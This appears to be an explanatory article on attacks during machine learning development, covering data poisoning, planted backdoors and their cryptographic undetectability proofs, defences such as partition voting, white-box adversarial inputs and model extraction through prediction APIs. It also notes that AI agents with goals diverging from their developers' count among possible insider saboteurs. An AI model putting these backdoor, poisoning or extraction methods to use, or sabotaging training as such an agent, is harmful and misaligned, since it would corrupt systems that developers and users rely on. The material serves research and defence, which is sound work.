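# Attacks on machine learning systems during development: reverse-engineering and sabotage of training

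## How a model is built and who can interfere

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. Someone who gains access to a model while it is being built can study it to find its weaknesses, or can change its data, code, settings or weights so that it performs worse or carries a hidden fault. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems, including these, and of defences against them. Attacks during development are older than today's language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against programs that generated signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

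Knowledge of these attacks comes from mathematical proofs, controlled experiments, incident reports and tests of defences. A proof shows what an attacker can do under stated assumptions, which a real system may not meet. An experiment shows that an attack works in one set-up, but not how often anyone attempts it. Incident reports show that someone attempted an attack, but usually give little technical detail. A test of a defence shows only how it performs against the attacks included in the test.

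### From data to release

The development pipeline consists of the people, data, code, machines and storage used to make a model, from data collection to release. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Outsiders can follow their development from end to end because their makers at ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published the data, code and settings along with the weights.

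The team used only publicly available datasets and recorded the version and licence of each. Some image collections are just lists of web addresses, so the team downloaded the pictures itself. The content at such an address can change after the list is compiled, according to *Development-time threats*, a chapter in the security guide of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Whoever controls the page at the time of download can therefore change a small part of the training data. This makes data poisoning possible, in which an attacker places chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Data can also be poisoned from inside a project. In *PLLuM* (2025), an account of a family of Polish language models, raw data first goes into shared cloud storage and data stewards then assign a partner organisation to process it, so several institutions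 handle the data before training starts.

Filters determine which of the collected data is used for training. The Apertus team removed personal information, toxic text, and pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. For the hundred best-documented languages in its multilingual web text, it kept only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. The amount of data removed can depend heavily on the exact wording of a rule. In one collection of images and text, excluding domains that had opted out removed roughly 2% of the data, whereas admitting only domains on a known list would have removed roughly 96%.

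Attackers can also read published filter code to learn what text will pass. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, points to published scripts, one of which removes any post-training response with 5% or more Chinese characters. That rule is meant to keep the model writing in English and is unrelated to security, but a security filter in the same repository would be just as easy to read. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, therefore recommends that developers keep their filters confidential, because an attacker who cannot study a filter will find it harder to write text that passes. This seems right, but secrecy also stops outsiders from finding honest mistakes in the filter, and the report does not measure how much protection secrecy provides.

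Pre-training comes next. The model processes long sequences of tokens (fragments of words and, in this case, codes for pieces of image and sound) and learns to predict the next token. Apertus 1.5 started from the finished weights of Apertus 1.0, and the smaller model then trained on about 4 trillion more tokens. This stage exposes the training code and a settings file, as well as the data. The team froze its list of datasets before each phase because a change midway would have made the sampling program silently repeat or skip documents.

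Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. The Apertus team trained first on example conversations, then on tasks whose answers a program can check, then on preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. The smaller model had a final stage that trained it towards the project's published charter of values. The parts exposed to tampering are the example conversations, the code that assigns rewards, and the instructions to the judge model that scores answers. On prompts designed to detect needless refusals, the smaller model refused 7.6% before training on the preference data and 79.0% after it. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the rates themselves mean little, but the increase suggests how much someone who controlled the preference data could change a model's behaviour.

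The team evaluated the models with a development suite of 37 benchmarks, further held-out tests, and manual checks in five languages before release. It also gave early access to outside bodies, including a Swiss federal laboratory for chemical and biological threats. Test sets are themselves a target, because an attacker could read them to learn which behaviour nobody will examine, or edit them to hide a loss of quality. One of the manual checks directly concerned poisoning. The team asked the models about publicly documented false narratives, of the kind that information campaigns plant for language models to pick up, and found that the models repeated them very little, though the check covers only narratives that have already been exposed.

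Training produces many files besides the final model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The first *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 of them, one for every 1,000 steps, along with the run's logged measurements and tools for finding out which data the model processed at each step. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained on AMD hardware, lists checkpoints from every major stage, configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols. Developers of closed models keep the same kinds of files private. An attacker may try to steal or replace any copy of these files, or to steal the credentials that let people and programs write to the storage. Stolen credentials give the attacker the same access their owner had.

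Developers first decide whether to release a model, then upload it. For Apertus, the safety and security lead made a recommendation based on the manual checks. The team then put the weights on Hugging Face, a public platform for models, behind a form that records users' agreement to the terms of use. Anyone who controls the publishing account can change what users download.

### What training computes, and where an attacker can alter it

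Let θ stand for all the weights together. A loss function measures in a single number how badly the model predicts the training examples. For a language model it is usually the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. At step t the program draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient g(t), a list with one slope for each weight, showing how the loss on that batch would change if the weight rose slightly. Then it moves every weight a little way downhill:

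θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Real training runs, including the one for Apertus, use a rule that also keeps running averages of earlier gradients, but someone can interfere at the same points.

Suppose a toy spam filter tracks two words, "prize" and a very rare word, with one weight for each. It adds the weights of the words present in a message to get a score s, and the probability of spam is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Spam is labelled y = 1 and legitimate mail y = 0. For a word that occurs in every message of a batch, the slope is the average of p − y. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every message. In a batch of ten messages, all contain "prize", eight are spam, and none contains the rare word. The slope for "prize" is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 its weight rises to 0.03. Many such steps bring the weight close to 1.39,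 where the filter gives these messages an 80% probability of spam.

An attacker with access to the data relabels six of the eight spam messages as legitimate. The slope becomes 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, the weight falls to −0.03, and the filter starts to count "prize" as evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker with access to the code can get the same weight without changing any labels, by flipping a sign in the calculation of g. Inspecting the data will not reveal this second attack.

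Tampering with the training settings is a cruder form of interference. With the learning rate η at 100 instead of 0.1, repeated steps on the same batch move the weight to 30, then 10, then about −10, then about 70, and it never settles.

Finally, the attacker can edit the saved file after training and set the rare word's weight to −20. Any spam that contains this word now passes, while messages without it score as before. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by the attacker, and the rare word is its trigger. Poisoning the training data with spam that contains the rare word and is labelled "legitimate" could produce a similar backdoor. The −20 is easy to notice in a file with two weights, but nobody can check 8 billion weights by reading them.

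A full-scale Apertus training run suffered from a harmful setting and altered data, though no attacker was involved. For the first run of the smaller model, the team doubled the peak learning rate used for Apertus 1.0. The higher rate had done well in small-scale trials, but that result did not carry over to the full run. The training text was also accidentally missing its English quality-web, mathematics and code portions, because the files were scattered across personal directories with no single manifest and the launch scripts found only some of them. The model's ability with text declined. Xu and colleagues report that the loss on text eventually recovered but the test results did not, and the team discarded the run and started again. Because both faults were present at once, it is unclear how much damage each caused. The episode suggests that a defender who watches only the loss curve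 may conclude too early that a run is healthy. The team also doubled the earlier peak learning rate for the 70-billion model, where the higher value did better than the original in trials and was kept. Since the same change was a mistake in one run and an improvement in the other, deliberate sabotage of this kind would be hard to tell from ordinary tuning.

### What attackers want

An attacker inside the pipeline may want to learn a weakness, degrade the model, or plant a backdoor. Learning a weakness requires only reading and copying. The other two aims require either sabotaging training or changing the saved weights afterwards. Sabotage of training is any deliberate, unauthorised change to the data, code, settings or machines used in training. Degradation makes the model worse, or makes training slower or more expensive.

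Sources define "sabotage" differently. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* reserves "model sabotage" for degradation and uses "model subversion" for planted behaviour. Subversion includes backdoors, a political slant present in every answer, and "secret loyalties", where a model would pursue the attacker's interests without any trigger. OWASP uses "sabotage" for poisoned data that produces unwanted results on regular inputs. A planted false fact therefore counts as sabotage under OWASP's definition but would more naturally count as subversion in *AI Integrity*.

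According to both works, degradation is comparatively easy to detect because it shows on ordinary inputs, which benchmarks measure, while a backdoor has no effect in tests that lack the trigger. This is surely correct for gross damage, but small damage could have an innocent explanation. When the Apertus team restarted its run with the right data and settings, it accepted a temporary drop of about two points on general text tests in exchange for adding images and sound. A drop of that size caused by a saboteur could be explained the same way. A backdoor also has a practical drawback for the attacker, because somebody still has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. NIST lists control of the model's later inputs among the attacker's requirements.

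How easily an attacker can find a weakness in a model depends on their access to it. White-box access means access to the model's weights and internal computations, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. With the toy filter, a white-box attacker can look up which word lowers the spam score, whereas a black-box attacker has to send altered messages one at a time and see which pass. NIST instead defines the terms by what the attacker knows. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data and settings, and it calls someone who has the weights but not the data a "gray-box" attacker. Once a developer publishes its weights, as the Apertus team did, everyone has white-box access and can study the model without breaking in. With a closed model, white-box access gives an attacker a large advantage. OWASP notes that a thief with a copy can test attacks without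 the rate limits, access controls and monitoring that surround the original.

### Who can reach the pipeline

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access to the pipeline. ByteDance, for example, said it dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both engineers, who handle data and weights every day, and executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Insiders matter most in post-training, where the data is mostly private. They can also study the data filters and write poisoned examples that will get past them. However, a developer that trains on its users' ratings lets the public influence post-training too.

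An outsider who breaks in, for example with an engineer's stolen password, gets the same permissions as an insider but has to work out how the pipeline is laid out. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, give insiders and terrorist groups a moderate likelihood, and think ordinary criminals will prefer theft and ransom, which pay better. They base these estimates on motives and means rather than a count of incidents. Their categories also overlap, since a state may recruit an employee.

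A project's suppliers include the firm that labels its data, the maker of a pre-trained model, the host of its machines, and the developers of each dependency (outside software that the project installs and runs). A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier's software, data, model or service. The supplier may be dishonest, or an intruder may have compromised it first.

An attacker who contributes public data needs no access to the developer's systems. Anyone can publish a web page or code repository that a crawler may collect. The attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect, although experiments have planted simple backdoors with as few as 250 documents. An AI agent that writes or runs code in the pipeline has insider access too, and Banerjee and Aarne include agents whose goals diverge from their developer's among the possible attackers.

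These people have different kinds of access, and NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's control over training data, labels, the model itself, source code, test inputs or queries. Someone who publishes a web page controls a small part of the data, while someone who writes a software library controls code. An engineer on the training team may control everything on the list, and a paying customer can usually only send queries.

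### How these environments differ from ordinary software development

Programmers normally test software on invented records and keep sensitive data in the live system, but training a model requires real data. The first of the seven particularities of AI development that OWASP lists is that the data in the development environment is real and often confidential, so protection designed for the live system must also cover the development environment. The source code, settings and weights kept there are typically critical intellectual property as well, which gives both thieves and saboteurs a reason to attack the same machines.

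OWASP also says that data, code, settings and weights need extra protection because a change to any of them can alter how the model behaves. In conventional software, a malicious change leaves a line of code that a reviewer can find. A model's behaviour is learned, so the influence of a poisoned training example ends up in the weights, which a reviewer cannot read line by line, and the example itself may be somewhere among trillions of tokens.

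The supply chain now includes data, models, model hosting and ready-made abilities for AI agents, as well as software. Development may also involve several organisations. For example, they may train a shared model on data that each keeps on its own systems (federated learning), merge separately trained add-ons into one model, or send a model to an outside service for conversion to another format. Such arrangements can reduce the harm from a single leak by spreading the data over more places, but every participant is another party that could send in something poisoned.

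OWASP devotes two of its seven points to outside software that runs during development. Data-processing libraries and the training framework may never be part of the finished product, so a security review that covers only what ships to customers will miss them. But they run alongside the training data and the weights, often with permission to read and write both.

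## What can be proved about hidden backdoors

A computer can search for a backdoor by scanning all of a model's weights, which are too many for a person to read, or by sending the model millions of test inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search of this kind, assuming that certain problems from cryptography are hard to solve. A search is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

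In one example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside firm, tests it on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the firm is dishonest and has kept a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out how to change a few minor digits in any application so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants. In this attack, the attacker builds the whole model, so someone who can only contribute public data could not carry it out.

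### A backdoor that opens to a signature

A digital signature scheme generates two keys. The owner of the secret signing key can compute a signature, a short string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check that the signature belongs to the message. Without the signing key, even someone who has seen valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing has only a negligible chance of producing a new one. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

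Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which specifies whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The backdoor activates only if every group meets its condition. With 20 groups, an ordinary input passes by chance about once in a million times (2⁻²⁰), while the attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most 20 signs. But anyone who examines the network can find the check and read off the secret bits, and anyone who collects enough altered inputs can work out the bits from them.

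A signature removes the second weakness. Treat the input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y for the answer that the attacker wants, and a string σ in places where small changes go unnoticed, such as the last digits of an amount. If h is the original model, the backdoored model computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y, and fills in the signature. With n-bit signatures, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

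If a tester with black-box access could reliably tell h̃ from h, the tester would have to send an input containing a valid signature, because the two models give the same answer to every other input. The tester does not have the signing key, so the test would be a way to forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption that they cannot be forged. A larger benchmark does not help, because its inputs will not contain valid signatures either. A customer who has bought one altered application also cannot use it to alter another, since each signature fits only its own message.

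An inspector with white-box access may recognise the signature check among the weights and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but still cannot find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the check in this construction.

They also proved that further training need not remove a backdoor. An attacker can build a network from three copies of the original and a final unit that takes their majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote does not change. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights. This seems less threatening in practice, because most engineers would be suspicious of a network that does not respond to training at all. The theorem also does not cover a defender who changes many weights at once by some other method.

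### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

The paper's stronger result concerns a defender who has the weights and the training data. It covers a restricted kind of model, which uses what researchers call random Fourier features. This model has one hidden layer. For each unit i in that layer, the program draws a list of random numbers gᵢ from a normal distribution, with one number per input coordinate, and a random shift bᵢ. These numbers never change afterwards. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the model's decision is the sign of

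Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying each coordinate of the input x by the matching number in gᵢ and adding up the products.

The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s, then draws each gᵢ from an altered distribution in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost always very close to a whole number plus one half. The attacker runs the rest of the training honestly. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input. Suppose that for one unit ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, which gives a cosine of about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s raises the total to 3.6. The three whole turns don't affect the cosine, but the half turn flips its sign, giving about −0.81. The same happens in every unit, so the weighted sum changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval. Most entries of s can be zero, which keeps the change to the input small.

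To detect this backdoor, a defender would have to tell the altered lists from honest ones. This is a form of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which involves deciding whether random-looking data has a hidden periodic pattern along one secret direction. An efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems to design encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The paper has a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), under a different assumption about the difficulty of finding sparse patterns in noise.

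The attacker in these constructions tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

The result does not cover neural networks in general. Training an ordinary network changes every layer, and nobody has shown that the pattern planted in the random starting values would survive. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave this question open. The backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get s. The paper's summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, is broader than its white-box theorems support.

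### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the supplier obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An honest supplier would obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets or private training data. The supplier converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network.

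A dishonest supplier adds a hidden branch to the circuit before obfuscating it. The branch uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient test can tell this string from a truly random one. The program stores one long string, and the branch runs only if the input contains both a seed that generates that string and a valid signature.

To see why an inspector cannot find the branch, suppose the stored string were truly random. With seeds of 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ seeds but 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so almost certainly no seed would generate it. The branch would then never run, the program would always behave like the clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The dishonest supplier instead stores a string generated from a seed, and no efficient test can distinguish that string from a random one.

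Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the guarantees of this kind of obfuscation were too weak for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the backdoored model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated. Their theorem therefore does not apply to a model like Apertus, whose makers published ordinary weights. An obfuscated network would stand out if every other supplier delivered an unobfuscated one.

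Language models pose a further obstacle because a prompt has no unimportant last digits in which to put a signature. Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding the signature in the prompt's wording by steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another, and they assume that a suitable method is available. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

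The defender in these proofs has a model but no example of the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used a game to study whether a defender could do better by examining each input as it arrives. The attacker first chooses an original model f from some class of models, and then the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker next builds a backdoored model from the same class that gives a different output from f on the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could too easily make the two cases look alike.

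With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise.

For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and learns from them to predict the answer to the input under suspicion. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input affected by the backdoor. If it contains none, the prediction differs from the original model's answer at most 0.5% of the time on average (1,000 divided by 200,000). The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises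 the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect model. Given enough repeats, the bounds in the proof guarantee success in roughly 98.5% of games.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires an unusually long series, so if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the questions used to sort the suspicious input. However, the class of all logic circuits of moderate size has no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

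Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work against every backdoor built into one. The learning defence also gives them little protection, because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs. But both results assume the worst case, in which the attacker can write any function into the model.

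An attacker who can only supply training examples has less freedom. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. In a language model, the label is the response that the attacker pairs with each prompt. If training on these examples installs the rule, training is a method for learning the rule from examples. A defender who has as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the same triggers. It also follows that poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

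Kaneko tested this on four open language models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants) was between 81% and 92%, and the models gave the attacker's response to 4–9% of ordinary lists. A defender who trained the same models on the same number of labelled examples identified triggers with 85–93% accuracy. A hard rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret coefficient, added the products and tested the remainder after division by 1,024. The backdoored models largely memorised their training examples, but both they and the defender did no better than chance on new lists.

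In practice, the hard part is getting the labelled examples. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two strings of text, the examples found this way worked as well as true ones. When it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that puts cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Control over the weights and the random numbers is therefore especially important for a defender, because tampering with them can create backdoors that label poisoning cannot.

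### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors includes one such method, which runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

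*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The approach comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. If a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, a user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. On average, the chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45%. After many repetitions with fresh values of u, the majority answer is therefore almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

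The same idea works for a suspect model if the quantity it predicts is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, asks the model about both, and extends the line through the two answers to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each point taken alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, and a model that is accurate overall is accurate on most inputs, so the attacker cannot corrupt many of the answers. The basic method can multiply the model's ordinary error by a factor proportional to the number of input coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

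The defender can check the model's overall accuracy with a few random samples and need not trust its maker in any other way. The defender must still assume that the true relation between inputs and answers has the required simple form. That assumption may be reasonable for some forecasts from tables of numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of the relation between a prompt and a good reply, so the theorems do not apply to chatbots. The paper presents the theorems as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

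### Outvoting poisoned data

A developer can obtain a guarantee against data poisoning by changing how models are trained. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into non-overlapping parts, train a separate model on each part, and have the models vote on every input. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) formally defines the method. A hash function, which is a fixed formula, assigns each labelled example to a part based on the example's content. Training must be deterministic, so that the same data always produces the same model.

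Suppose that 50 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 35 to 15 that a message is spam. Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nine changed votes would still leave a majority of 26 to 24, while ten could produce a tie, which a fixed rule would then decide. An attacker therefore cannot overturn the result by adding or removing up to 9 examples, whatever the examples contain. Rewriting an example counts as one removal and one addition, because the new version may land in a different part, so the guarantee covers up to 4 rewritten examples.

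The guarantee can also cover backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it holds for inputs that contain a trigger, provided that the trigger would not have caused errors if the models had been trained on unpoisoned data.

The protection partition voting gives depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Other methods may not do much better. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient training method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

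Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because with 50 parts each model learns from only 2% of it. Using more parts allows a larger lead in the vote but makes each model weaker, and the predictions of weaker models differ more often.

This trade-off is much worse for language models. For a simple backdoor, 250 poisoned documents can be enough. To guarantee a result against that many, a developer would need a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on no more than 0.2% of the data. All of them would have to run for every reply. They would also need separate starting points, because if all 500 started from the finished weights of one earlier model, as Apertus 1.5 did, poison in that model's data could reach every one of them. Voting suits questions with a few fixed answers, but two models can write equally good replies that share hardly a sentence. If the models vote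 on each word instead, the attacker needs to win only one important vote.

These proofs set firm limits as long as their assumptions hold. For example, if digital signatures can't be forged, no black-box test can certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. But the theorems don't show how often real attackers succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a supplier who already controls the model or its random numbers, and Levine and Feizi assume a fixed number of poisoned examples.

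## Experiments on what inside access reveals about a model

The proofs about backdoors concern attackers who build or alter a model, but an intruder who only reads the files can also learn a lot. With the weights, the intruder can compute gradients, which show how to alter an input so that the output changes as much as possible. The training data shows what the model wasn't trained on. If a malware detector was trained on no files of a certain type, for example, its verdicts on that type are unreliable. Filter code and test sets show what will get past the developer's checks, and training logs record how the model was trained, including failed runs like the one the Apertus team discarded.

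The evidence for these gains is uneven. For filter code, Banerjee and Aarne offer a plausible hypothetical rather than an experiment. In their scenario, set in 2028, foreign intelligence officers steal the credentials of pre-training engineers, work out what the company's filters let through, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass. The experiments deal mostly with a model's weights and its architecture, meaning the type, size and arrangement of its layers.

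### What the weights are worth

Take a classifier like the toy spam filter, but with n features. It computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "spam" if s is positive. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, to keep the change hard to notice. If the changes are δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, the score moves by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

No term can be larger than ε·|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible increase is therefore

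ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and reversing all the signs gives an equally large decrease. With 1,000 features, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each feature contributes 0.001 and the score moves by 1.0. A message that scored +0.5, which the filter rated 62% likely to be spam, drops to −0.5 and 38%, although no feature has moved by more than 0.01.

An attacker who picks the signs at random typically shifts the score by only 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03, because most of the contributions cancel. Knowing the weights therefore makes the attack about thirty times stronger in this example. A defender can use the same formula to work out which messages are safe, since no change of this size can flip the classification of a message whose score is more than 1.0 away from zero. Training that penalises large weights narrows the range of scores at risk.

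For small changes to its input, a neural network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum, with the slope of the score for each input value in place of the weight. Someone who has the network's weights can compute all these slopes in one backward pass. The fast gradient sign method then changes each input value once, by the same small amount, in the direction given by the sign of its slope. Stronger attacks repeat this in smaller steps.

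An ordinary user can estimate the slopes by changing one value at a time, if the service returns a precise score. The classifier with 1,000 features requires 1,001 queries. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this method would take about that many queries for each step. Text is harder still, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01. Much of the benefit of stealing the weights is therefore that the thief needs fewer queries, which matters more when the service limits them tightly.

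### Measured success on current models

Recent tests tend to compare different models rather than different levels of access to the same model. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, ran 16 attacks that rewrite a harmful request so that a chatbot will answer it. The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on closed models and 36.8% of the time on models with published weights. None of them needs the weights, and the attackers used no inside knowledge of either group, so secrecy does not explain the difference.

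The same experiments also suggest that a low success rate can mean the model was too weak to follow the attack. The rewriting produced newly harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups (20.4% and 21.2%), but some open models gave harmful answers to plain requests and not to the rewritten versions. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests and only 24.8% of the rewritten ones. The survey also tested four attacks that require the weights, but only on open models, whose weights are public.

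*PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks on models that read both text and images, has a similar design. The paper tests the attacks mainly on the open models used to generate them, and also on six closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both the model and the level of access differ between the two groups, so either could explain a difference in success.

Queries alone can be enough to attack a model on some tasks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking program by trial and error on the target's own responses. When the target had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the program's rewordings cut the target's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Against models that write free-form answers, the program beat a strong rival method in four of six settings. At least on the first task, a thief who wanted the same result would gain little from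 the weights, because they could save only 20 queries.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

If a service gives precise enough answers, a customer can work out the weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this for several kinds of model. The simplest is logistic regression, the type used in the toy filter. Turning round its formula for the probability p gives

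log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

which is a linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries determine all of them.

A customer needs three queries to recover b and both weights of the toy filter in which an attacker had set the rare word's weight to −20. An empty message returns p = 0.5, so b is zero. A message containing only "prize" returns 0.80, which gives a weight of 1.39. The rare word alone returns about 0.000000002, which gives a weight of −20 and exposes the backdoor. If the service rounded its answers to two decimals, the last reply would be 0.00, and the customer would learn only that the weight is below about −5.3.

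Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy each of their test models, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. At Google's prices this would have cost less than $0.10. On Amazon's service they copied one model with 650 queries and another with 1,485, the second in about two and a half minutes. They also copied decision trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

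Returning only the label, without the probabilities, slowed copying but did not stop it. Label-only attacks produced copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times more queries than attacks that used the probabilities.

One of the 2016 experiments compared levels of access to a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. The aim was to reconstruct a recognisable face for each person. An attacker who only sent queries needed about 20,600 per face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to build an approximate copy of the model, then ran a white-box attack on the copy. This took about a twentieth as many queries as the query-only attack, and the pictures looked the same as those made with the real weights. An intruder with the real weights would have needed no queries. The model was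 tiny by present standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models.

### One layer of a language model

These methods do not scale to large language models, which have far more weights, contain components the equations cannot handle, and take words rather than adjustable numbers as input. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how to recover the final layer exactly, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity.

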